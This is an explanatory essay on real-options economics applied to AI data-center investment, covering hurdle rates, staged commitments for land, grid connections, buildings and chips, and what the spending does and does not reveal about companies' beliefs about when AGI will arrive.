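# AI data-center investment as real options, and what it shows about expected AGI dates

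## What is a real option, and how does it apply to an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A large one takes years and billions of dollars to build, and companies spend much of that money before anyone knows how much computing customers will want. Companies therefore try to keep some choices open. Economists call such a choice a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business action later, such as building, expanding, delaying or stopping.

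News reports use the phrase "investing in AI" both for companies that have kept this freedom and for companies that have given it up. Both kinds of investment have taken place at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. In February 2026 TeraWulf, which develops and operates data centers, announced that it was buying the site of about 750 acres. It paid $200 million in cash plus a 6.8 percent stake in a TeraWulf affiliate, as Construction & Demolition Recycling reported from the seller's filing. In July TeraWulf (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had signed a 20-year lease there that should bring in about $19 billion in rent. The cash TeraWulf put into the site in February was roughly one percent of that rent, and at that point it did not owe a building to any tenant.

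### Financial options and real options

A financial call option is a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose an investor pays $5 for the right to buy a share at $100. If the share rises to $130, the investor exercises the option by buying at $100, and is $25 ahead after subtracting the $5. If the share falls to $70, the investor lets the option lapse and loses only the $5. That $5 is the option premium, the amount a holder pays to keep a choice open, whether as a separate fee or as part of a higher price.

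In 1977 the economist Stewart Myers applied the idea to factories and research programs and coined the term "real option" (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017, *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*). A firm that could build a plant has the right to pay the construction cost, which corresponds to the $100, and receive an asset of uncertain value. If the asset's value falls, the firm can choose not to build, and then loses only what it spent to obtain the opportunity.

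Real options also differ from financial options. Most do not trade on any exchange, their terms are often vague, and one can expire without notice because a rival has moved first. Trigeorgis and Reuer also warn against using the word "option" loosely. A firm that dabbles in several small ventures does not hold options unless each venture brings a claim on some later opportunity, and a claim the firm must act on is not an option either. A press release about a future data-center campus therefore creates no option unless the company holds land, power or a contract clause that secures the opportunity. Building in phases creates no option if the company has already promised to finish every phase.

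### Net present value, and when it misleads

Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because today's money can earn a return in the meantime. At a rate of 10 percent a year, $110 next year has a present value of $100. If the Hawesville rent came in twenty equal yearly payments of $950 million, its present value at that rate would be about $8.1 billion, still about forty times the cash price of the site. The net present value of a project is the present value of all the cash it should bring in, minus the present value of its costs. Business schools teach students to invest if the net present value is not negative.

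Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows with a small example why the rule fails when a firm can postpone the decision. A firm can build a factory at once for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The average future price is thus $100, and the usual calculation at 10 percent gives

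−800 + 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … = −800 + 1,100 = 300.

The value is positive, so the rule is to build. But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. The table compares that plan with building today and with waiting a year and then building regardless of the price. Pindyck does not discuss the last plan, but it helps to explain the result.

| Plan | Present value if the price rises | Present value if the price falls | Average |
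|---|---|---|---|
| Build today | $800 | −$200 | $300 |
| Build next year in any case | $773 | −$227 | $273 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | $773 | $0 | $386 |

Waiting and then deciding whether to build is worth $86 more than building today. Delay alone would cost the firm $27, because the first year's income is worth more than the saving from paying for the factory later. But the right not to build adds about $114, because it spares the firm a factory that would cost $800 and be worth only $550.

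Pindyck makes the same point by counting the lost option as a hidden cost. A firm that builds today gives up an option worth $386, so the full cost of the factory is $1,186, more than the $1,100 it is worth. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis instead adds the value of the options that come with a project to its ordinary net present value. He calls the total the "expanded" net present value, which here is $300 + $86 = $386.

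The result depends on the investment being irreversible, or sunk, which means the firm cannot recover the money if it drops the project. If a disappointed owner could sell the factory next year for more than $740 of its original $800 cost, building today would again be the better plan. An asset's reuse value is what it is worth in its next best use or on resale, and the higher it is, the less reason there is to wait. Specialized assets tend to have low reuse value. A steel plant can only make steel, so its value falls along with demand for steel. Pindyck notes that even general-purpose goods such as computers resell for well below what they cost new.

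The decision also depends on the cost of waiting, which is the income or competitive position a firm loses by investing later. In the widget example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the first year of sales is then worth more than the option to wait. For AI chips, the loss can be large. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts it at no less than the open-market rent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, which is $2.40 an hour, or about $21,000 for each year a chip sits idle.

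### The parts of a data center and the parties who pay

A data center combines assets with different reuse values: land, a connection to the power grid, a building, a cooling system, and the chips with their networking and storage. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, prices a modern 200-megawatt AI training site at $8.2 billion.

| Part | Cost | What bears on its reuse value |
|---|---|---|
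| Extra power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | New grid connections take four years on average, so other users may want an existing one |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | Often custom-built; hotter chips can make the cooling obsolete |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | Useful life of roughly four to six years for the chips |

Computing equipment thus accounts for about two thirds of the investment and ages fastest. It also depends on the building's cooling. Air cooling can handle about 10 to 15 kilowatts per rack (a cabinet of servers), but a rack of recent Nvidia chips draws 60 to 80 and the next generation draws 130 to 250 or more. A building that suits one generation may therefore need expensive work before it can house another. Van Nieuwerburgh reports the view of industry optimists that "compute is compute" and that plenty of other customers would take over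 unwanted capacity, but also lists costly redeployment among the risks. Record-low vacancy supports the optimists for now, but reuse value matters most when demand has fallen short for everyone at once.

At Hawesville, the power connection has reuse value. The lines that fed the smelter will feed the data center, and TeraWulf will pay for the upgrades. Reuse has taken years, however. The smelter closed in 2022, and the local utility has since lost about $40 million in transmission revenue, according to the energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) submitted to the state.

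Several kinds of company share the costs of such a site:

- An AI lab, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, develops the models and needs the computing.
- A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Oracle.
- A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave or Nscale.
- A developer, such as TeraWulf, secures land and power and puts up the building.
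- Lenders and other outside investors supply much of the money. Morgan Stanley, in a forecast that Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cites, expects $2.9 trillion of data-center spending through 2028, of which $1.5 trillion must come from outside the hyperscalers' own cash flow.

The roles overlap. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to more than 300 megawatts at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). In August, Anthropic joined two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC, to set up a company that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic, which Macquarie (2026) describes as the anchor tenant.

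Two contracts for similar numbers of megawatts can also cover different parts of a data center. At Hawesville, Kentucky, TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 to $4.0 billion on buildings and site works, while Anthropic is to pay about $10 billion for the servers on top of its rent. At a campus in West Virginia, Anthropic rents the computing itself from Nscale, for $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. That is $7.5 billion a year, compared with less than $1 billion a year in rent for 401 megawatts at Hawesville. The Hawesville lease costs less per year and runs longer, and it lets Anthropic choose the chips. When Anthropic signed it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear which chips the company would install.

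Hyperscalers used to build and own their data centers, but they now rent more of them. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that they do this partly because renting is faster and conserves cash, and partly to hedge against uncertainty about how much computing, and what data-center design, they will need. If the tenant can leave, that uncertainty passes to the landlord and its lenders, who risk losing the tenant.

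### The main kinds of real option

The widget example involves an option to delay. Trigeorgis illustrates this option with an oil company that holds a one-year lease on undrilled land. Just before the lease runs out, the option is worth max(V − I, 0), where V is the value of the finished project and I is the cost of building it. The company builds if V exceeds I and otherwise lets the lease expire. TeraWulf was in a similar position at Hawesville between buying the site and signing a tenant, but it made a further commitment while it waited. In March it signed a 15-year electricity agreement with minimum charges, which still needed approval from the state's utility regulator.

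A company that builds in stages pays for one part at a time, and each payment buys the right to decide on the next. Meta, for example, is building about 2 gigawatts of a Louisiana campus called Hyperion that could eventually reach 5. An option to expand is a right to add to something that already works. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, used such an option in August 2025 to take more space at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). Headline figures can include options that have not yet been used. In the same announcement, Fluidstack's three leases came to about $6.7 billion over their first ten years and about $16 billion if it also used all its rights to extend them, so the other $9.3 billion was not yet committed.

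Other options limit losses. Meta will occupy Hyperion under five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, which Van Nieuwerburgh notes lets it shrink its presence at various points. Meta can also end the lease and abandon the site, but it must then cover any gap between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. For an owner with no such guarantee to pay, the right to abandon makes a project worth max(V, A), where A is the reuse value, so the project is never worth less than its parts would fetch elsewhere.

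The last of the main kinds is the option to switch use. TeraWulf has moved from cryptocurrency into leasing space for computing. These leases made up about 83 percent of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue from digital assets fell by 69.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). Those figures cover the whole company, so they do not show how many of the old buildings could be used for the new business.

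### From spending to beliefs about AGI

Some observers take the size of the spending as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is near, reasoning that companies would not spend so much unless they expected it soon. *the biggest bet in history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the $2.5 trillion that five hyperscalers have committed, half of it already spent, as a bet on AGI. Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, argues that nothing short of AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. That claim is about what would make the spending profitable, and only indirectly about what the buyers believe. Flexibility might weaken the inference from spending to belief, because the right to build later costs less than building, so a firm can buy it with less confidence. Suppose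 the firm in Pindyck's example gives the high widget price only a 10 percent chance. It would expect to lose $100 by building today, but it could sensibly pay up to $77 for the right to decide next year. An outsider who mistook that $77 for the first installment on an $800 factory would greatly overestimate the firm's confidence. How much this matters for data centers depends on how much of the money has bought such rights, and how much has gone into buildings and chips that their owners could not resell for what they paid.

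## When does uncertainty delay investment, and when does it speed it up?

In Pindyck's widget example, waiting one year removes all the uncertainty. Uncertainty about demand for computing will not end on a known date, so a company needs a rule for deciding when to build while a project's value keeps changing. McDonald and Siegel derived the standard rule in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, final version 1986), and their model is central to Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. The rule gives a strong reason to delay in some conditions and almost none in others, and economists have since found cases in which uncertainty leads firms to build sooner. Theory alone does not establish which effect is larger, but *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* reports that US manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was higher.

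### How far value must exceed cost

The firm in the model can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The cost is sunk, and the right to invest never expires. V moves at random around a steady trend, much as a share price does. The firm should invest once the ratio V/I reaches a hurdle of

b/(b − 1), where b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²].

- r is the risk-free interest rate.
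- s is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.
- d is the cost of waiting, as a yearly percentage of V. It equals the return that investors require from a project of this risk, minus the rate at which they expect V to grow. Pindyck compares it to the dividend on a share, which goes to the share's owner and not to someone who merely holds an option on it.
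- b shows how strongly the option to invest responds to V. If V rises by 1 percent, the option's value rises by about b percent.

The hurdle follows from two conditions. Before the firm invests, its option is worth aV^b, where a is a constant. When the firm invests, the option must be worth what the firm gets by using it, so aV^b = V − I. Both sides must also rise at the same rate as V increases, because otherwise the firm would gain by investing a little sooner or later. That gives abV^(b−1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V/b = V − I, so V/I = b/(b − 1).

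The table shows the hurdle at an interest rate of 4 percent. The last column applies it to the 200-megawatt training site that Van Nieuwerburgh priced at $8.2 billion.

| Cost of waiting (d) | Volatility (s) | b | Hurdle for V/I | Value needed before building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 | $16.4 billion |
| 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 | $30.6 billion |
| 25% | 40% | 3.76 | 1.4 | $11.2 billion |
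| 25% | 20% | 11.67 | 1.1 | $9.0 billion |

When waiting costs little, even ordinary volatility means that a project should be worth twice its cost before the firm builds, and doubling the volatility almost doubles that required ratio of value to cost. Pindyck considers volatility of 20 to 30 percent a conservative range for many projects. When waiting costs 25 percent a year, the required ratio falls most of the way back to 1, because few mistakes are likely and large enough to justify giving up a quarter of the project's value each year for the chance to avoid them. If the cost of waiting is extremely high, the firm in effect has to invest now or never, and the ordinary net-present-value rule applies again. At high but less extreme costs, waiting can still make sense. McDonald and Siegel calculate that a firm may sensibly hold out for a value 20 percent above cost even when it expects that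 value to fall by a quarter over the coming year.

The 25 percent is only an illustration, and the right figure for AI chips is hard to estimate. An owner who has bought a chip but cannot run it loses the chip's full market rent. A buyer who has not yet ordered loses less, because a chip bought next year will also work for about five years. If rents hold steady, the buyer gets the same income a year late, and waiting costs little more than a year's interest. Waiting costs much more if rents are falling or customers are signing with someone else. Waiting can also save money if building costs fall. McDonald and Siegel extend their formula to changing building costs, and if the cost of the same capacity fell by 20 percent a year, the hurdle of 1.4 in the table would rise to 1.7.

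Higher interest rates can raise or lower the hurdle, depending on what is held fixed. Pindyck holds d fixed, so raising the interest rate r from 4 to 8 percent lifts the hurdle in the first row from 2.0 to 2.8, because the firm saves more by paying later. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth fixed, so d rises along with r and the hurdle falls to 1.6.

### Why only bad news is a reason to wait

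Volatility includes both good and bad surprises, but only the bad ones justify waiting, which economists call the bad news principle. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a draft of an article published in 1983, states that a firm should invest at once if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that coming news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Good news doesn't affect this comparison, because a firm that has built will profit from it and a firm that has waited can still build.

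In the widget example, the expected cost of a mistake is $114 and a year's delay costs only $27, so the firm should wait. Raising the high price from $150 to $300 increases the net present value of building today from $300 to $1,050, but waiting is still better by $86, as before. Cutting the low price from $50 to $30, however, raises the advantage of waiting from $86 to $186.

A company that expects AGI to make computing enormously valuable has a good reason to want data centers, but if it could build them just as easily next year, the size of the payoff is no reason to build them this year. The size affects timing only when a company that builds late loses part of the payoff. A company that is more confident of good news has more reason to build now, because bad news is less likely. Pindyck's firm would build at once if it thought the high price was more than 88 percent likely.

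Bernanke adds that uncertainty delays investment only if waiting will reduce it. If nobody will know more about AGI in a year than they do now, uncertainty about AGI gives firms little reason to wait a year. Firms may also wait when every available investment would make money, because they could pick the wrong kind. In Bernanke's example, an energy-importing country faces a new cartel that may or may not last. Energy-saving machines are the better choice if the cartel lasts, and energy-hungry machines are better if it collapses, so investors wait until the outcome is clearer and then invest in a burst. A data-center developer faces a similar problem when choosing a cooling system.

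### Rights to expand and rights to resell

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) found in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the right to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the right to sell capacity later increases it.

The widget example shows both effects. If the firm had to build today or never, it would build, for a gain of $300. It waits only because it can also build next year, and waiting becomes less attractive as the cost of building later rises. If the factory would cost more than $990 next year instead of $800, the firm should build today. A good resale price also favors building today, because it limits the loss if the news is bad.

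Many data-center deals include both a right to expand and a right to leave. An option on the neighboring building lets a tenant start small without being shut out if demand grows, while the right to leave after a few years makes it less risky to start big. An outsider who knows only that a company's contracts are "flexible" therefore cannot tell whether the flexibility has raised or lowered its current spending.

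### When construction takes years

Long construction times can also make uncertainty either delay investment or speed it up. In *Time to build, option value, and investment decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) study projects that a firm pays for in stages. The firm can't build faster than some maximum rate and earns nothing until the project is complete, but it can slow down or stop as news arrives. Each payment buys the right to continue, so the firm has a reason to hesitate at every stage. Majd and Pindyck find that this makes uncertainty reduce investment more, and that even with moderate uncertainty, the simple net-present-value rule could lead a firm to invest far too much.

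Bar-Ilan and Strange, in *Investment Lags* (1996), found that uncertainty can speed up investment when there is a long delay between the decision and the first income. A firm that waits for good news may still be building when prices are highest. Without a construction lag, waiting means giving up today's income, which the firm knows, but with a lag it means giving up income from some years ahead. Greater uncertainty makes both very high and very low future income more likely, but the firm can limit its losses by abandoning the project.

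Maoz (2008) reworked the model in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* and found that uncertainty encourages investment only if the lag is long enough and the uncertainty is small. Otherwise, it discourages investment. Longer lags widen the range of uncertainty that encourages investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* gives an extreme case in a related model, where a firm with a long enough lag and no discounting of future income builds the same amount at the same time as it would if it knew the future.

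The two lines of work differ mainly in whether the firm can pause halfway. Because grid connections are slow, a company that waits for proof of demand before applying for one may miss several years of sales. This is a reason to start early on the slow parts of a data center, but a much weaker reason to buy chips early, since chips age quickly and the company can install them once the site has power.

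### Spending to obtain an opportunity

Uncertainty makes options more valuable, so when it rises, a company that already holds the right to build waits longer, and a company that has to buy the right will pay more for it. Pindyck points to oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other oil-bearing land, but cut development spending and produced less oil. Someone who looked only at lease prices would have thought the industry was optimistic about oil.

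An early investment can also give a firm a later advantage over its rivals, such as lower costs. In Kulatilaka and Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options* (1998), a firm with such an advantage captures more of the market if it turns out to be large, and loses only its early stake if it turns out to be small. Greater uncertainty can then favor investing early, if the advantage is big enough. A cloud company might hope to gain this kind of advantage by running very large clusters of chips before its rivals do. It gains none if rivals can learn the same skills a year later at the same cost.

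Spending can also be the only way to get information. In *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a preliminary draft from 2026, Crouzet and Eberly contrast building a factory with running a drug trial. News about wages and material costs reaches a company whether or not it builds the factory, so it can wait for that news before deciding. Nobody learns whether a drug works without running the trial. In their model, uncertainty that only spending can resolve makes a firm more willing to start, because it can stop if the results are bad. With an interest rate of zero and volatility of 40 percent, the firm would start a project even if its expected cost were 8 percent higher than its payoff.

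AI data centers involve both types of uncertainty. A lab that wants to know what a model trained with ten times as much computing power can do has to get that computing power and train the model. But it can learn what customers will pay for AI, or how well a new cooling system works, by watching other companies. It can also learn something from a rival's larger model once the rival releases it. Investing in order to learn is therefore a better reason to build some large training clusters than to build capacity for serving customers.

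### When rivals can take the opportunity

McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that can vanish without warning while the firm waits, for example because another company launches a better product. This risk lowers the hurdle in the same way as a higher discount rate. A 20 percent yearly risk lowers the hurdle in the first row of the table from 2.0 to 1.3, and the one in the second row from 3.7 to 1.8. In the widget example, suppose there is room for only one factory and a rival may build it. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the place is still free next year, so the firm should build today if it thinks the risk of losing the place is above 22 percent.

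*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) studies several firms that each choose when to add capacity, knowing that the others are choosing too. As the number of rivals grows, the option to wait quickly loses value, and firms invest when a project is worth little more than it costs.

*A Note on Competitive Investment under Uncertainty* (Pindyck, 1991) shows that uncertainty still reduces investment when anyone is free to enter the market. Suppose we change the widget example so that any company can build an $800 factory next year. If demand rises, newcomers will build until the price drops from $150 to about $73, where a new factory just covers its cost. If demand falls, no one enters, but the existing factories remain and the price stays at $50. A factory built today would then be worth only $714, less than its $800 cost, so no one should build it. Competition removes the reward for waiting,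 but it also removes the $150 price that an early builder would have received if demand rose.

Competition speeds up building most when the first company gets something that later ones cannot have, such as the only site with a power connection or a customer on a long contract. Even then, companies can pause during a race. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models rivals investing in a risky technology whose results arrive late. Although these rivals fear being beaten, they alternate between periods of shrinking investment and periods of none.

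### The race for land and power

Cahn used similar reasoning about data centers in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 Sequoia Capital essay. Cahn asks the reader to imagine controlling the world's only AI company and being certain that AI will matter as much as the internet. Cahn thinks such a company would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed and put its power plants in the right places, rather than commit to several years of spending at once. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot do this, Cahn argues, because each has a cloud business to defend and must respond when another spends more. Land, power and labor are also scarce, so a company that does not secure them now may lose them to someone else.

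The comparison between a sole owner and a group of rivals fits the models well. It also makes spending weaker evidence of what a company believes, because two companies with identical expectations about AI could build at very different speeds if only one of them had competitors. Cahn concludes that the debate over AI spending is about its speed, not its eventual size.

Other parts of the argument go further than the models do. Scarce land and power explain a rush to secure sites better than a rush to equip them. If a rival may buy the last site with a grid connection, a company has a reason to buy it first, but not yet a reason to fill it with chips, unless the seller or the utility requires it or customers will not wait. The company could pay a high price for the land and then delay building, as oil companies did in the 1980s.

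Cahn also suggests that overbuilding may be a rational defense, since only companies that can survive large write-offs can stay in the race. In models of lost opportunities, competition pushes the hurdle down toward 1, the point at which a project's value covers its cost, but not below it. A company that builds a data center it expects to lose money on must gain elsewhere, perhaps by keeping its existing customers or discouraging a rival from building. Cahn gives the size of the cloud market, about $250 billion at the time, but doesn't estimate how much of it a slower company would lose.

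Finally, Cahn describes a loop in which committing more makes companies more confident, which leads them to commit more. But in the models, firms become more confident only when they learn something about demand, costs or their own project. If Cahn is right, some of the confidence executives express results from the spending and so can't have started it.

In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, Cahn argues that big technology companies are driving their suppliers to invest more by absorbing the risk that demand for AI will disappoint. By Bernanke's rule, a supplier has little bad news to fear if its customer has promised to pay even if demand disappoints, so it can sensibly build at once without having a view about AI.

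### When AI itself improves quickly

Rapid technical progress gives buyers another reason to hold back. Cahn cites industry experts who say no one will train a leading model twice in the same data center, because the chips will be out of date by then. A company that expects faster progress therefore has more reason to worry about owning the wrong equipment.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this worry for ordinary firms that adopt AI, not for the companies that build data centers. Tewari works at an investment firm that specializes in AI. In the model, a firm can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait a year. Full deployment earns money immediately, but its cost is sunk, and the system benefits only partly from later improvements in AI. With a pilot, the firm earns nothing this year but learns how to use AI well, then decides whether to deploy fully after seeing how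 far AI has advanced. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing from it.

A pilot is better than waiting if the skills it builds add more to the value of next year's decision than the pilot costs. Uncertainty about AI progress raises the value of both piloting and waiting, because the firm can choose not to deploy if progress is disappointing. It doesn't change the value of deploying now as long as expected progress stays the same.

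Faster expected progress makes all three choices more attractive, but by different amounts. The table uses Tewari's formulas and example values for a firm whose system would capture 60 percent of later improvements. Full deployment costs 2 units, and today's level of AI is 1.

| Expected level of AI next year | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.00 | Wait |
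| 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | Deploy now |
| 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.16 | Pilot |

The firm should deploy at once if it expects moderate progress, but run a pilot first if it expects faster progress, even though faster progress makes AI more valuable to it. A system installed today would miss 40 percent of the improvement, while a firm that has run a pilot can install next year's version and benefit from all of it. If the firm could upgrade an installed system easily enough to capture 90 percent of later improvements, it should deploy now even at the highest rate of progress in the table.

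The numbers are illustrative, but a data-center owner faces a comparable choice. A building whose power and cooling can handle the next generation of chips is like a system that is easy to upgrade, so it is safer to build early. If a building is tied to one generation, an owner who expects rapid progress may have reason to start smaller. A company that believes AI will soon be far better therefore won't necessarily spend heavily on today's hardware.

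Tewari leaves out strategic competition but notes that one can subtract a fixed cost of delay from the value of piloting or waiting. Even a modest cost could change the answer. In the last row of the table, immediate deployment would be the better choice if entering the market late meant a loss of 0.18, about 9 percent of the cost of full deployment.

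## Where can a data-center project be stopped, and how much has been spent by then?

A company building an AI data center pays for it in steps and can still stop after most of them. The early steps take years but cost little, and about two thirds of the money goes into chips near the end. However, some early steps commit the company to payments for a decade or more, long before it has spent much.

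### What a gigawatt costs

The neocloud IREN has disclosed the cost of a data center for Microsoft and of the chips and servers inside it. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the data center itself at $14 to $16 million a megawatt and the chips and servers at $29 million a megawatt. At those prices, a one-gigawatt site costs about $15 billion without chips and servers, which add another $29 billion, so the owner has spent about a third of the total before the chips go in.

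Cleary Gottlieb's ranges are much lower, at $8 to $14 million a megawatt for the shell and $21 to $31 million with chips and servers included. Much of the gap may come from how each source counts megawatts. IREN's figures are per IT megawatt, which covers only power for the computers, while a gross megawatt also covers cooling and everything else on the site. IREN has 1.6 gross megawatts for each IT megawatt. Dividing its costs by 1.6 gives $9 to $10 million for the data center and $27 to $28 million in all, both within Cleary Gottlieb's ranges. Cleary Gottlieb does not say which kind of megawatt it means, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

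It also can't explain every difference. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors takes to mean gross power. Bank of America's estimate that month was $49 billion a gigawatt, or about $57 billion for sites focused on AI. Newer chips may explain part of the remaining difference.

The share of the money spent before the chips varies less than the totals. It is 33 to 36 percent at IREN and 32 percent in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a 200-megawatt training site. Cleary Gottlieb puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30 to 50 percent.

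### From land to operation

The table follows a site with one gigawatt of IT power, using IREN's costs. The grid terms, which vary by utility, come from AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the published conditions under which Ohio's largest utility serves new data centers.

| Step | Usual time | Money at risk | What the owner can recover | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Depends on the seller | $200 million in cash at Hawesville; less for an option | Resale value | A request for power |
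| Grid study | 45 to 60 days | $100,000 | Nothing | An offer of a connection |
| Grid contract | 60 days to sign | About $0.4 billion per gross gigawatt for new lines in one Ohio project | Little or nothing | Equipment orders |
| Transformers, generators, turbines | Up to 18 months; five to seven years for new gas turbines | Deposits, then the full price | Resale, while supplies are short | Construction on schedule |
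| Permits | Varies by state | Interest on the earlier spending | Nothing | Construction |
| Building | 18 to 36 months, including design | $14 to $16 billion in total | Sale or lease to another user | Room for chips |
| Power | Three to four years after the request | Minimum charges for up to 12 years | Relief on up to a quarter of the capacity, if another customer takes it | Chips that can run |
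| Chips | Ordered 12 to 18 months ahead | $29 billion | Rent or resale, falling with age | Income |
| Operation | Three to seven years per set of chips | Electricity, staff and minimum charges | Electricity and staff costs, if the owner shuts down | New chips in the same building |

AEP Ohio accepts an option on land as proof that a developer controls it, so a developer can request a gigawatt of power without owning any land. The serious commitment comes with the grid contract, which requires a developer who cancels before the power comes on, or delays by more than a year, to repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on the connection. Once the power is on, that obligation ends and the minimum charges begin.

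New transmission lines are expensive, but they cost much less than the data centers and chips they will power. The developer SB Energy is paying $4.2 billion for lines to a planned ten-gigawatt campus in Piketon, Ohio, according to AEP Ohio's parent company, which expects power to reach the site in 2029 (AEP 2026). At IREN's prices, the lines would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of the campus's data centers and chips.

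Equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Lightwave's *The death of the cookie-cutter data center* gives lead times of up to 18 months for switchgear, backup generators and large transformers. A company that wants its own gas-fired power plant has to wait longer. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the lead time for new turbines at five to seven years. A builder that drops out can probably sell its equipment, or its place in line, as long as other builders still want the equipment.

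Permitting can stop a project that its owner wants to continue. New York paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year from July 14, 2026, and Cleary Gottlieb says air permits for natural gas hold up projects in many places. Meanwhile, the owner keeps paying interest on the land and the grid connection.

Customers may have taken on part of the risk by the time chips arrive. Microsoft's prepayments cover about a third of IREN's chip costs, so IREN has to fund about $19 million of the $29 million cost per megawatt. On its more recent contracts, IREN collects 45 to 55 percent in advance.

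The last chance to stop before buying chips also comes earlier than the table might suggest. To have chips running on the day the building opens, a company has to order them a year or more ahead, when the building is perhaps half finished.

### Working backwards through the decisions

The value of being able to stop at each step depends on what the owner would do at later steps, so the calculation works backward from the last one. Suppose the land and grid connection cost $1 billion, the building $15 billion and the chips $29 billion. After running costs, the finished site will be worth $60 billion if demand for computing is strong and $25 billion if it is weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The costs are close to the disclosed ones, but the two values are invented, and the example ignores interest.

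- **Operation.** Once the chips are in place, the owner runs them even if demand is weak, because they still earn more than they cost to run.
- **Chips.** If demand is strong, buying chips brings in $60 billion for $29 billion, a gain of $31 billion. If demand is weak, it would lose $4 billion, so the owner sells the empty building instead, for perhaps $6 billion.
- **Building.** The finished building is therefore worth either $31 billion or $6 billion. The average is $18.5 billion, which is more than the $15 billion it costs.
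- **Land and grid.** Suppose that news arrives before construction starts and moves the chance of strong demand to either 80 or 20 percent. At 80 percent the building is worth $26 billion and the company gains $11 billion by putting it up. At 20 percent the building is worth only $11 billion, so the company stops. If both kinds of news are equally likely, the prepared site is worth $5.5 billion.

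| What the company commits to on the first day | Average result |
|---|---|
| Land, grid, building and chips | Loses $2.5 billion |
| Land, grid and building | Gains $2.5 billion |
| Land and grid only | Gains $4.5 billion |

A company with the same beliefs about demand would reject the project on the first set of terms and accept it on the other two. Even a pessimistic company might buy the site. If it saw only a 10% chance of good news, committing to the whole project would lose it $10.9 billion on average, but the prepared site would still be worth $1.1 billion, slightly more than its price. Land purchases and grid requests are therefore weak evidence that a company expects strong demand, while chip orders are much stronger.

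### Why companies secure power early and chips late

In the example, getting the land and the grid connection a year early costs only $0.1 billion at 10 percent interest. Holding a full set of chips without power for a year would cost $2.9 billion in interest, plus about $5.8 billion in lost value if the chips last five years. A late grid connection is expensive because the finished building earns nothing until it is connected.

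Crosier and colleagues offer an explanation for why high electricity prices don't quickly bring more power. Power plants are also slow to build, and the investment is hard to reverse. Each new plant lowers the price of electricity, including what its owner earns from older plants, so in their model the best choice can be to stop building while demand is still growing. In July 2026, the capacity auction at PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., attracted only about 525 megawatts of new supply for 2028–29. PJM's demand forecast for the same period had risen by roughly 2,000 megawatts, mostly because of data centers.

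Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes a strategy that fits these costs. The company aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips), as quoted by Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic says it commits early because computing is scarce, and adds that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

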